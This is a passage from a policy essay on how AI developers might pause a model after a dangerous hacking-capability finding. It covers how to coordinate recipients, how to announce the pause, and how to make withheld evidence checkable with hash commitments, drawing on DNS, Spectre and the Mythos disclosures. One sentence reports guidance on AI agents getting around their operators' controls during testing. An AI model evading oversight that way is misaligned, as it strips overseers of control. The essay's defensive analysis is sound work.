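The proposal assumed that the government would build on a 2023 executive order by President Biden, which required developers to report some test results. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His own June 2026 order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), created a clearinghouse, but for software flaws. A separate part of the order, on dangerous models, directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to use classified tests to decide which models have advanced hacking skills. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out any licensing requirement.

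*Policy Pulse* points out that this gives AI companies a way to notify the government but doesn't say how the information reaches the people who have to defend their own systems. The order partly addresses this by also letting the government help choose the trusted partners who receive a model early, but a water company outside that group still doesn't get the information.

The White House launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon run it jointly, and that the White House declined to name the companies taking part. Gold Eagle can coordinate repairs but can't order them. At the launch, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (SC Media, 2026) noted that the government had not explained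 how it would protect sensitive data. According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (ExecutiveGov, 2026), the working system checks incoming reports, removes duplicates and opens a case for each valid one in CISA's existing disclosure platform. Experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) thought the government had promised too much, though they expected some help in deciding what to patch first.

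In the water example, Gold Eagle could accept a report of the controller's flaw, but it has no obvious place for the finding that a model broke into 7 of 10 networks.

The agencies that O'Brien and co-authors hoped would do this work have also changed. They wanted Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute to test models. The Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). They also wanted CISA to lead on hacking. CISA helps run Gold Eagle, but it had no visible role in the White House's new AI security task force when Geller (2026) wrote *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* in October.

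That same month, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents get around their operators' controls during training or testing. The recommended steps include notifying the government, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices give no guidance to a developer that finds a dangerous capability in a model that has not evaded its controls. Congress may yet do more. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear.

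### Who could coordinate today

A coordinator needs the technical skill to tell a serious finding from a weak one, and has to keep the evidence safe. It should be independent enough to disagree with the developer. It also needs some power to warn people or publish, because otherwise the developer can ignore it.

| Candidate | Technical skill | Secure handling | Independence from the developer | Power to warn or publish |
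|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | High | High; can test in classified settings | Good, but close to the White House | Can warn other agencies; has stopped publishing |
| UK AI Security Institute | High | High | Good, but relies on developers for early access | Publishes results; can't compel developers |
| EU AI Office | Still developing | Legal duty of confidentiality; less experience with secret material | Strong | Strongest legal powers |
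| Frontier Model Forum | High, through its members | Depends on its members | Weak | Can warn members quickly |
| Independent non-profit | Varies | Usually the weakest | Strong if developers don't fund it | Free to publish; can't compel developers |

On paper, CAISI comes closest to the proposed clearinghouse. In May 2026 its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, and experts from other agencies can join the tests. Earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic continue on renegotiated terms, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing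 as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

By November, however, the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, as ABC News reported in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) adds that the White House had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. A developer can still use CAISSI to check a finding, but the public now has little reason to expect CAISSI to publish one against the wishes of the developer or the White House.

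Reporting to the US government also carries a risk for the developer. Other developers will have noticed that export controls followed Amazon's report on Fable 5. O'Brien and co-authors wanted to protect companies from regulatory penalties for what they report. Without that protection, a company has a reason not to run the test. Some companies will report anyway, as OpenAI did when it notified the administration about its Astra model.

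The government might also want to use what it learns. The NSA defends government systems but also breaks into foreign ones. heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* notes that the June order does not require flaws to be disclosed publicly, and concludes that the NSA and others will end up controlling them. That may be too pessimistic, because the order directs the clearinghouse to coordinate repairs and distribute patches. That risk is still a good reason not to make an intelligence agency the only recipient.

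The UK AI Security Institute has the advantage of still publishing its evaluations. *Policy Pulse* contrasts the classified US tests with the institute's public evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which passed 71.4% of the institute's expert-level hacking tasks. But the institute can test unreleased models only because developers let it. If it published a finding over a developer's objection, it might lose access to that developer's next model. A US developer may also be unable to give the institute material that the US government has classified.

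The EU AI Office depends much less on the developer's goodwill. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand documents, test models itself and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Developers must also report serious incidents to it. It is probably the best placed of the five to deal with a developer that won't cooperate. It has less of a track record in testing models, so it would rely more on outside experts to judge whether a finding is real.

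The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that includes several of the leading AI developers, who are best able to check whether their own models have the same capability. But they are competitors, and O'Brien and co-authors found that fear of leaking trade secrets and breaking competition law had discouraged them from sharing test results. In 2014, US authorities eased a similar fear about competition law by assuring companies that sharing information about cyber threats would not normally raise competition problems, and they could give AI developers a similar assurance. Even so, the forum would be a poor judge of whether one of its own members was withholding too much, and developers outside it might never get the warning.

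An independent non-profit could start work without a new law and hire people who don't have security clearances. CERT/CC is a loose precedent. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, published by the Federation of American Scientists in September 2026, proposes a related body that would accredit and fund outside evaluators. It argues that claims about AI safety still rest on tests that companies run themselves or buy from firms they have chosen. Such a body could also hold embargoed evidence, but it would become an obvious target for foreign spies and have far less protection than a government agency.

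None of the five could do the whole job well enough. For a developer that pauses in late 2026, the UK institute looks like the best choice to check the finding, since it has the technical skill and regularly publishes. The Frontier Model Forum could warn other developers, and CISA could handle any software flaws. A separate body could keep a copy of the evidence, so that publication wouldn't depend on an organisation that needs the developer's cooperation for its other work.

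### How many people to tell

Each recipient can help but could also leak the evidence. If each of *n* recipients independently has a probability *p* of leaking during the embargo, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 10% with 10 recipients, 40% with 50 and 63% with 100.

The 1% is only an illustration, and the true figure will vary a lot. It grows with the length of the embargo and the number of people each recipient has to involve. Information can also get out without anyone leaking it on purpose. Companies had to prepare fixes for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown across many products, and some of that work was visible to outsiders. Google planned to publish on 9 January 2018 but did so on 3 January because press reports and speculation had already started.

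The formula also shows how a group can grow too large. When 50 organisations already know, adding one more raises the chance of a leak by only 0.6 percentage points, because there is a fair chance that one of the others will leak anyway. Since each addition seems to add little risk, the coordinator may never consider whether 15 well-chosen recipients would have been better.

One useful way to choose recipients is to ask what the information would let each of them do before the release date. A manufacturer can write a patch that protects every water company using its controller, while a water company can protect only itself. This favours telling manufacturers, cloud providers and other organisations that protect many people at once. It also favours telling different recipients at different times. If the risk of a leak builds up evenly over a 12-week embargo, a water company told two weeks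 before the end adds a sixth of the risk it would have added if told at the start.

The size of the group should also depend on what is shared. In the water example, leaking the success rate would do much less harm than leaking the logs. A coordinator can therefore share the general warning with a large group but should share the logs with very few people.

One objection is that this favours large companies. Tech Brew's *Anthropic loosens the lid on Mythos*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Anthropic's Project Glasswing included around 50 technology and finance companies and the Pentagon by May 2026. A rural hospital is less likely to get into such a group and less able to recover from an attack. If the coordinator also keeps the membership secret, as the White House has done with Gold Eagle, those left out can't tell that they should ask to join. Naming the members could make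 them targets, but a coordinator could still publish its admission criteria and the number of members.

### What recipients may pass on

Glasswing also shows that the terms recipients sign can be too restrictive. Anthropic gave its partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that was very good at finding software flaws. Quartz (2026) reports that the original agreements required partners to keep their findings inside the programme. A bank that found a flaw in widely used software might therefore have been unable to warn another bank that relied on the same software.

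In May 2026, under pressure to be more open, Anthropic changed Glasswing's confidentiality terms. A spokesperson told Reuters that Glasswing had never had a specific non-disclosure agreement, and that Anthropic had written confidentiality into the partners' contracts at their request. *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026) reports that partners wanted assurances before they shared sensitive findings, and feared that attackers would target them. Under the new terms, partners may generally say that they take part, and may share findings, tools and code with other companies' security teams, regulators, open-source maintainers, the press and the public. They must still follow the usual responsible disclosure norms.

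This is Anthropic's own account of who wanted the restrictions, but the motive is plausible because a company has good reason to hide the weaknesses in its own network. That doesn't justify silence about a flaw in a product that thousands of others use, and the original terms seem to have treated both kinds of flaw alike.

The restriction mattered more because repairs were already slow. *Policy Pulse* reports that by 22 May Anthropic had formally reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75 of them. While most flaws remain open, users need to know which products to isolate or watch, and partners can't help them if they aren't allowed to speak to them. But some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down, so letting partners send more reports to the same few volunteers could make the backlog worse. The new terms are most useful where they let partners warn users or offer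 maintainers a finished patch.

For capability findings, O'Brien and co-authors suggest information-sharing agreements like those the Department of Homeland Security already uses. These would restrict what recipients do with the information, require them to report any breach immediately, and settle how to handle freedom-of-information requests. These terms all protect the finder. The Glasswing episode suggests also protecting outsiders by allowing recipients to warn anyone exposed to the danger, as long as they don't reveal how to exploit it or whose systems are affected.

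### When the coordinator fails

A good coordinator can still run out of money, as the CVE programme nearly did in April 2025. MITRE ran the programme under a $57.8 million contract with CISA that was due to expire on 16 April. Yosry Barsoum, a vice president at MITRE, warned that a break in service could affect "all manner of critical infrastructure" (Virginia Business, 2025). CISA extended the contract the night before it ran out. The extension lasted only 11 months, until March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Throws Lifeline to CVE Program with Last-Minute Contract Extension* (2025).

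Members of the programme's board responded by launching the CVE Foundation, a non-profit meant to keep the programme stable and independent (Tenable, *MITRE CVE Program Funding Extended For One Year*, 2025). The immediate danger has since passed, as *Policy Pulse* reports that the programme's funding became a protected budget line in January 2026.

The same newsletter describes a less visible failure in NIST's National Vulnerability Database, which adds severity scores and other details to CVE records. Government inspectors found that its backlog had grown from about 13,000 entries to more than 27,000, and that its scores matched those of independent assessors only 12% of the time. The database never closed, so a user could easily have kept trusting it. CAISSI's recent silence is a similar problem, since a coordinator can keep its offices and staff and still stop doing the work others rely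 on.

An embargo on a capability finding is more vulnerable to a loss of funding than the CVE programme was, because fewer people would notice. Thousands of companies learned within hours that CVE numbers might stop, and they complained. If a coordinator holding secret evidence lost its funding, only the developer and a few recipients would know that the publication date was at risk, and the developer might be relieved. A developer that intends to keep its promise can give a second copy of the evidence to an organisation in another country, or at least one with a different funder, and authorise it to publish on the agreed date if the coordinator can't.

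## Announcing the pause without revealing the finding

A developer has to tell the public that it has paused, even if it privately briefs only a few people. The announcement reveals that a model can do something alarming, and some readers will try to work out what it is and how to get another model to do it. The developer has to explain the pause without giving those readers much help.

### Four levels of information

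A developer's knowledge of a capability finding can be divided into four levels. The examples below use the imagined developer, here called Larch, whose unreleased model, L4, broke into copies of water treatment networks.

| Level | Example | Does the pause announcement need it? |
|---|---|---|
| That the model crossed a danger threshold | L4 has reached a level at which Larch's safety policy requires a pause | Yes |
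| The domain and the measured result | Hacking: L4 reached the pump controls in 7 of 10 attempts | Yes, but in broad terms |
| The method that produced the result | The prompts, software tools and extra training that Larch used in the tests | No |
| The outputs themselves | The test logs, including a working exploit for one manufacturer's controller | No |

If Larch says only that L4 crossed a threshold, readers can't tell whether to worry about their computers or about a pandemic. Naming the domain solves that, and a number shows how serious the result is. OpenAI gave no such number in August 2026, when it said it could not rule out a critical hacking capability in Astra.

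Larch can disclose the method and the outputs later because they are the parts an attacker could use, but outsiders would also need them to check Larch's claim.

Even naming the domain of the finding can reveal too much if the domain is narrow. An announcement that mentions "attacks on water treatment plants" suggests to an attacker where to look, whereas "hacking" gives away almost nothing. In two well-known security cases, outsiders worked out a lot from information that seemed just as harmless.

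### The DNS flaw of 2008

By March 2008, security researcher Dan Kaminsky had found a serious flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names such as example.net into the numeric addresses that computers use. When a DNS server doesn't have an address stored, it queries another server and stores the reply. Each query carries an ID number with 65,536 possible values, and the server accepts the first reply with the right number. An attacker who guesses the number can plant a false address and send visitors to a fake website. Researchers had known about this kind of attack, called cache poisoning, for years.

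The attack had seemed impractical because the server stores the real answer once it arrives and then stops sending queries. *Details of the DNS flaw revealed* (Edge, 2008) explains how Kaminsky got round this. He made the server look up a series of names that probably didn't exist, such as foo1.example.net and foo2.example.net, and each one gave him another chance to guess. His forged replies also contained a false address for the server in charge of the whole domain, so one correct guess let him take over all of example.net. In his tests this took less than 10 seconds.

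DNS companies met at Microsoft in March and prepared patches in secret. On 8 July they released the patches together, and Kaminsky said he would explain the flaw about 30 days later at Black Hat, a security conference. He asked other researchers not to speculate in the meantime.

The public notices described the danger and the remedy but not his technique. US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team, said researchers had found "extremely effective" ways to poison caches, and recommended sending each question from a randomly chosen port. An attacker then has to guess the port as well as the ID number, which raises the number of combinations from 65,536 to as many as 4 billion. This advice showed that the attack depended on guessing, so anyone trying to rediscover the technique only had to work out how an attacker could get enough guesses.

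People started trying to work out the flaw immediately. On 9 July Bellovin (2008), in *Multiple DNS implementations vulnerable to cache poisoning*, pointed out that a 1995 conference paper had described the basic idea. On 21 July Halvar Flake, a security researcher who had done almost no work on network protocols, posted a guess to a mailing list. He had spent a few minutes every other evening reading an introduction to DNS. His guess included the series of made-up names and the forged referrals. It was close but incomplete, according to *Kaminsky's DNS Issue Leaked?* (natron, 2008).

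Matasano, a security company that Kaminsky had briefed, revealed the rest the same day. It had written a full explanation to publish in August, and somebody posted it on the company's blog, apparently by mistake. Matasano took the post down and apologised, but Dagon (2008), in *DNS issue accidentally leaked?*, noted that the apology made things worse, because attackers now knew which of the many circulating theories was right.

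According to CircleID's *Day 30*, attack code was public by 23 July, and the first possible attacks were reported on 28 July. The secret had lasted only 13 of the planned 30 days. By the time Kaminsky gave his talk on 6 August, patches protected more than 120 million broadband users, or 42% of subscribers. He said it had gone better than he had any right to expect.

Flake disagreed that silence would have given defenders more time. In *DNS Speculation* (2008), he supposes that a person with some background in security needs *N* days to work out the flaw, while a clever criminal with money at stake might need only *N*/4. Without public guessing, nobody finds out what *N* is, and defenders go on believing they have a month even if *N* is four days and the criminal has the answer after one.

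Paul Vixie, who coordinated the vendors' response, had already answered people who wanted to guess the flaw. In CircleID's *Not a Guessing Game*, he writes, "If you guess right, you can control the schedule, is that what you want?" The dates mostly support him. Nobody published attack code in the 13 days before a correct guess became public, and someone published it two days after. Flake may still be right about the most capable criminals, who would have had no reason to publish what they found.

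The leak also shows the risk of sharing a secret to win over a sceptic. Thomas Ptacek of Matasano had publicly doubted Kaminsky's claim. iang (2008) reported on the blog Financial Cryptography that Kaminsky briefed Ptacek by telephone, and that Ptacek then told his readers he had been wrong and they should patch. His endorsement probably persuaded some people to act, but the briefing also gave the secret to Matasano, which leaked it 11 days later.

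### The Spectre and Meltdown flaws

The Spectre and Meltdown vulnerabilities, made public in January 2018, came from a feature of most modern processors called speculative execution. To save time, a processor predicts what a program will do next and starts the work early. Google's researchers found that an attacker could exploit this to read passwords and other data that should have been inaccessible.

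Nobody announced anything about Meltdown in advance, but the repair itself gave clues. Linux developers work in public, so everyone could see their patches, which separated the memory of the operating system's core from that of ordinary programs. The patches had an innocent explanation, because they also prevented a less serious attack that was already known, but that attack didn't seem to justify the hurry. On 20 December 2017 Corbet observed in *The current state of kernel page-table isolation* that such a change would ordinarily take years of debate, especially as it slowed computers by about 5%. The developers were rushing it through, and had merged some of it at a stage when they normally accept only important fixes. Corbet wrote that it had "all the markings of a security patch being readied under pressure from a deadline".

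On 26 December an engineer at AMD, a chipmaker, told the public Linux mailing list that AMD's processors didn't need the patch. His explanation mentioned speculative memory access, which came close to naming the flaw. On New Year's Day, the blog post *The mysterious case of the Linux Page Table Isolation patches* (python sweetness, 2018) connected the clues. Comments had been removed from the code, and the main documentation was missing. Microsoft had begun making a similar change to Windows in November. The developers were also copying in people at Intel, Amazon and Google, which suggested that the flaw affected cloud computing. The post correctly concluded that companies were keeping a hardware flaw secret, but its guess about how the flaw worked was wrong.

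Google published on 3 January, six days early, which shortened an embargo of about seven months by only around 3%. The secrecy was less successful than that figure suggests. According to The Verge's *Keeping Spectre Secret* (2018), researchers at Graz University of Technology had independently found the problem and written a working exploit by 3 December. When they told Intel, they learned that the company already knew.

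These two cases are only weak evidence that announcing nothing is safer. The DNS flaw did stay secret from March until July and came out within two weeks of the first notice, but a patch reveals much more than a pause does. An unannounced pause also leaves the public with no way to hold the developer to it.

### What could give an AI finding away

The most basic thing a pause announcement can reveal is that the capability exists. For software, Google Project Zero concluded that announcing a flaw without details doesn't materially help attackers. All complex software has flaws, so Project Zero reveals little by saying that it has just reported one in, for example, Android's media server.

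The same reasoning works for an AI capability that experts already expect, but not for a surprising one, because other developers then learn that it is attainable and worth pursuing. How much this helps them depends on what they would need to reproduce it. If L4's skill came from a much larger training run than anyone else has attempted, few organisations could follow. If it came from a technique that needs few resources and also works on released models, the announcement could start a search like the one for Kaminsky's flaw, with thousands of people experimenting in their spare time. Larch should therefore run the same tests on released models before it announces the pause. If those models also show the capability, it should spend a few days improving safeguards before the announcement.

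Changes to safeguards can reveal as much as the Linux patches did. If Larch's public chatbot suddenly refuses questions about pump controllers a day after the pause, users will guess that the finding concerns water plants. Larch could avoid this by introducing several new restrictions together, including some it had already planned. This would inconvenience more users, but probably only for a while.

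Larch also has to be careful about naming the organisations it has warned, because a list of them could give the finding away, as the addresses on the Linux emails did. Public advice can give it away too. If Larch tells companies to separate office computers from industrial equipment, it identifies the weakness, just as the advice about random ports did. Small operators still need that advice, so Larch could ask CISA to include it in routine guidance that also covers several other weaknesses, without mentioning L4.

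### Two ways to announce first

Google Project Zero's trial of early notices is the closest precedent for announcing that a finding exists while withholding its details. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team publishes the vendor's name, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the 90-day deadline expires. It withholds technical details, proof-of-concept code and anything else it thinks would materially help someone find the flaw.

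Willis explains that the main aim is to help downstream vendors. A phone maker, for example, often doesn't know that its chip supplier has received a report, or even that the supplier has finished a patch. An early notice lets the phone maker ask when to expect the patch and plan its own update.

By 3 November 2026, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page for that year listed 44 flaws within their deadline, 57 closed cases and 6 flaws still unfixed after the deadline. For closed cases, the page has a column for the date the first known user's device received protection. That date is blank or "unknown" for 46 of the 57, so it is too early to say whether repairs are reaching users faster.

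In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), Schneier likes the added pressure on vendors but worries that the notices could cause needless panic because they omit a flaw's severity, and that Google benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products. Five of the six overdue flaws in 2026 are in Google's own Android and Pixel products, which is somewhat reassuring about its motives. The risk of panic seems more serious for AI, because a report that a developer has stopped work on a dangerous model is much more frightening than a report of another bug in Windows.

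The entries may also help attackers slightly more than Willis suggests. Of the 44 open flaws, 30 are in Apple's code for handling images. Attackers already know that image code is a good place to look for flaws, but they can now see that one team keeps finding them there.

An organisation can reserve a CVE number while a flaw is still secret and fill in the public entry later, so everyone working on the repair can refer to the flaw without describing it. When the DNS patches came out on 8 July 2008, Microsoft and Cisco both used CVE-2008-1447, as security curmudgeon (2008), in *Major DNS vulnerability announced [CVE Question]* noticed the same day. Somebody had almost certainly assigned the number beforehand. Meltdown's number, CVE-2017-5754 (kees, 2018, *security things in Linux v4.15*), likewise dates from the year before the flaw became public.

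People can't tell from the number how the flaw works or whether it is real. But the number is permanent, so they can notice if the entry stays empty.

### A public record for capability findings

A coordinator could combine these two devices. When a developer reports a capability finding, the coordinator would reserve a number for it, and when the developer announces the pause, the coordinator would publish an entry like this one:

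| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number | CF-2027-003 |
| Developer | Larch |
| Domain | Hacking |
| Severity | Requires a pause under Larch's safety policy |
| Date of finding | 7 January 2027 |
| Who holds the evidence | UK AI Security Institute |
| Outside check | Under way; result due 1 February 2027 |
| Evidence due | 5 April 2027 |
| Status | Withheld |

The status would later change to "published", "overdue" or, if the finding turned out to be wrong, "withdrawn". The coordinator would keep every old entry and show every change of date, so that a developer couldn't quietly move its deadline. The severity field is there because of Schneier's objection.

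This record would be harder to run than Project Zero's. Project Zero mostly lists other companies' flaws, but an AI developer would list its own findings and could avoid embarrassment by not reporting them. The record would therefore miss the developers that people most need to watch, unless a law or contract required them to report. It would also contain only a few entries a year, so each would attract far more attention than one among dozens. To limit what an entry reveals, the coordinator should accept only domains from a short list of broad ones, such as hacking or biology.

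### A model announcement

Suppose Larch pauses on 11 January 2027, four days after the finding, and announces the pause the same day. It has already tested its released models, reported the controller's flaw to the manufacturer, and given the logs to the UK institute.

> Larch today stopped training its unreleased model L4. Only staff testing its safeguards can still use it. The pause does not cover Larch's released models, which could not do what L4 did in the same tests.

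These lines give the scope of the pause. "Paused development" would be too vague, because Larch could stop training and still let hundreds of employees use the model. The sentence about released models reassures customers and gives attackers less reason to experiment with those models. Larch can include that sentence only because it ran the tests.

> In tests, L4 broke into copies of real computer networks without human help in 7 of 10 attempts. Larch's safety policy requires a pause at this level.

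Larch gives the threshold, the broad domain and the result as its grounds for the pause, but leaves out the water plants, the controller and how it ran the tests. Leaving these out is acceptable only if it doesn't mislead people about the danger. Three of the seven successes relied on one previously unknown flaw, which the manufacturer will soon patch. If all seven had relied on it, the statement would make L4 sound much more capable than it was, and Larch would need to say that the result depended on a single flaw.

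> The UK AI Security Institute has the full test logs and is repeating the tests. It will announce by 1 February whether it gets the same result. Larch has privately warned organisations that can reduce the danger.

In the DNS case, Richard Bejtlich, a security specialist, complained that people who advise executives can't just tell them to "trust Dan" (Bejtlich (2008), in *Re*). Vixie replied that Dan Kaminsky had shown the flaw to a group of DNS experts, who were now publicly backing the warning. Larch similarly names the institute to support its warning. The institute tests many kinds of capability, so naming it doesn't hint at the target. Larch doesn't name the organisations it has warned, because their names would suggest what the target is. Larch could also publish a hash commitment, a digital fingerprint of the logs that readers can later check against the released files.

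> Larch will resume training only after the institute confirms that new safeguards stop at least 99 of 100 such attacks. If Larch changes this condition, it will say so before it resumes.

The figure of 99 is only an illustration, but some figure is necessary, because if Larch promised to resume "when it is safe", it could resume whenever it liked. The condition also depends on somebody other than Larch. Larch may have good reasons to change the condition later, for example if the tests turn out to be flawed, and the second sentence lets it do so, but not unnoticed.

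> Larch will publish its test report on 5 April 2027, whether or not the pause has ended. The report will list anything it leaves out and give the reason. The public record number is CF-2027-003.

Larch sets the report's release date separately from the end of the pause. Otherwise it could keep the evidence secret for as long as it stayed paused, or resume work and decide that nobody needed the report any more. It doesn't promise to publish everything, because the prompts and parts of the logs may still be dangerous in April.

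Reporters will then ask whether the networks belonged to banks, hospitals or power companies. Larch should refuse to comment on any guess, because if it denies the wrong ones, the first time it declines to deny one will reveal the right answer. It also shouldn't ask people to stop guessing. Kaminsky tried that, and Bejtlich thought such requests attract the attention they are meant to avoid.

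## Making withheld evidence checkable

In its announcement, Larch asks the public to believe in a danger that they can't inspect. A developer can't prove such a claim while keeping all the evidence secret, but it can let a few outsiders examine the evidence now and make sure that everyone can check it later. Anthropic made the most detailed attempt at this so far when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026.

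Anthropic gave only its Glasswing partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could repair important software before other companies had similar models. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. One test involved turning known Firefox flaws into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the ability to turn flaws into working attacks as one of the main reasons for restricting the model.

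Over 99% of the flaws had no patch, so Anthropic couldn't describe them. Carlini and colleagues admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published hashes, or digital fingerprints, of 15 withheld documents: seven reports on flaws and eight proofs of concept. They promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within "90 plus 45 days" of reporting the flaw to whoever could fix it.

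### How a hash commitment works

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Anthropic used a public standard called SHA3-224, which produces 56 characters. For the input "abc", the string always begins e642824c, and changing one letter produces a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the file. A developer can therefore publish the string now and the file in four months, and anyone can then run the function on the file and compare the result with the published string.

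Suppose Larch commits to a document with one line:

> L4 broke into copies of water treatment networks.

This commitment is unsafe because a reader can hash the same sentence with "bank", "hospital", "water treatment" and other guesses until one of the hashes matches. A laptop can try a million guesses in seconds, and a match reveals exactly what Larch left out of its announcement.

To prevent this, Larch adds a long random string *r* to the document *m*, hashes them together, and publishes only the result, *c* = H(*r*, *m*). If *r* contains 256 random bits, a reader who guesses the sentence correctly still has to find *r* among 2^256 possible strings. On the release date, Larch publishes *r* and *m*, and readers check that they produce *c*.

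The same kind of guessing works on any very simple file. Carlini and colleagues concede in a footnote that the files behind their hashes "could be empty". The SHA3-224 hash of an empty file always begins 6b4e0342, and none of their 15 hashes does, so none of the files is empty. However, a file with a few random words in it would also pass this test.

The commitment also has to bind the developer to one document. Carlini and colleagues justify their scheme by the difficulty of working backwards from a hash, but that mainly protects the secret. It must also be hard to find any two documents with the same hash, because a dishonest developer could prepare such a pair in advance and later reveal whichever suited it. With SHA3-224, finding a pair would take about 2^112 attempts, which is far from feasible.

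Anthropic later set up a public ledger of hashes that uses a longer version of the function. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each hash, including the title, location, technical details and severity of the flaw, but does not mention a separate random string. Leaving it out is probably safe for a full report, because nobody could guess several paragraphs word for word. The random string matters much more for a capability finding, which can be as short as "7 of 10" and therefore easy to guess.

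### What a matching hash proves

A matching hash proves that the document existed when the hash was published and hasn't changed since, but readers can confirm the publication date only if somebody else saw the hash at the time. The ledger gives a "date committed" for each entry, but Anthropic (2026) takes this date from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than when it computed or first listed the hash. An independent copy solves this problem. The day after the dashboard appeared, Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied its headline figures to a public security mailing list, so Anthropic could not have changed those figures unnoticed. A message with one hash of the whole ledger would also have proved that every entry existed by that day.

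The hash doesn't show that the document is true. For example, Anthropic has since published *ANT-2026-P23DVQM2 · wolfssl/wolfssl*, a report on a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that encrypts internet connections. According to the report, Anthropic found the flaw by analysing the code and had not yet reproduced it by running the software. The flaw later received a CVE number, which readers can learn from the CVE record but not from the hash.

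It also doesn't show that the finding is important. In Anthropic's *ANT-2026-VV0PRKKV · wolfssl/wolfssl*, Claude rated another flaw in the same library "high", while the outside security firm and the maintainer rated it "medium".

Finally, the committed documents may not be typical. Someone who seals ten predictions and opens only the correct one will seem more accurate than they are, so readers need to know how many hashes there were and what happened to the rest. The choice of targets also matters. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) expects the model to do best on widely used software like the code it was trained on, and worst on medical devices, industrial control systems and the like. If so, even a hundred genuine flaws in browsers would be little evidence about a hospital's scanners.

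### Whether the documents appeared on time

The 135 days ended on 20 August for a flaw that Anthropic reported on the day of the announcement. The announcement gave no reporting dates, so outsiders couldn't work out the deadline for each document.

On 17 July the announcement still showed only hashes. One was for a report on a certificate flaw that had become public on 7 April. Anthropic usually publishes 45 days after a patch, so this report would have been due around 22 May. On 17 July it was probably still within the outer limit of 135 days. Whether Anthropic had published all 15 documents by 20 August is not established.

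The later ledger doesn't settle the question. By late August, Anthropic had published *ANT-2026-7DG11TPA · wolfssl/wolfssl*, a report on a flaw that let attackers forge certificates. Even if this is one of the three cryptography flaws on the April list, its ledger hash covers a differently formatted document and was computed with a different hash function. To keep the April promise, Anthropic has to publish the original files.

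There is better evidence about the ledger itself. On 9 June, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data, counted ten findings that had passed the 90-day mark without Anthropic revealing them, and 168 more that would pass it within 30 days (Garrity, 2026, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). This wasn't necessarily a breach, because Anthropic's policy allows extensions and a further wait after a patch. But *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the ledger then received no update until late August, when the ten findings were at least 168 days old. Unless Anthropic had withdrawn them or granted long extensions, it was more than a month late in revealing them.

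Garrity also found that the "public reveal" dates in the ledger didn't match the days on which the entries actually changed, so someone who first looked at the ledger in September would have thought Anthropic had published on time. Anthropic has since improved on this by updating the ledger about once a month, but readers still need their own dated copies to catch a late release.

### What the ledger reveals at each stage

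On 2 November 2026 the ledger held 7,349 entries. Each one starts almost blank and fills up as the flaw moves towards publication:

| Stage | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has not yet told the maintainer | The hash and the commitment date |
| Anthropic has sent the report | Also the status, the severity ratings and the date of discovery |
| The disclosure window has closed | Also the project, the type of flaw, an identifier and the document behind the hash |
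| Anthropic withdrew the entry before revealing it | The hash and the commitment date, struck through and marked "withdrawn" |

The newest entry that day showed only a hash, the date 1 November and the label "pre-disclosure". For an entry one day older, readers could see that Claude and an outside firm had both rated the flaw "high", but not which software it was in. Revealing this much is useful because people can follow the number and severity of the secret findings without learning where to look for them.

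Anthropic never removes a hash, so it cannot quietly drop its mistakes. But a withdrawn entry stays sealed, so nobody outside can tell whether the finding was wrong or was withdrawn for an innocent reason, such as the flaw already being known or an edit to the report changing its hash. By Garrity's count in September, Anthropic had marked 247 entries as withdrawn or duplicate and 202 as fixed.

In November, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals after discovering that many of the findings it had reported were duplicates, and it explained the change on its website. A ledger's total can therefore be wrong even when the ledger contains thousands of authentic hashes. An outside reviewer could reduce this problem by opening a random sample of the withdrawn entries and publishing the reasons they were withdrawn.

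### Outside reviewers

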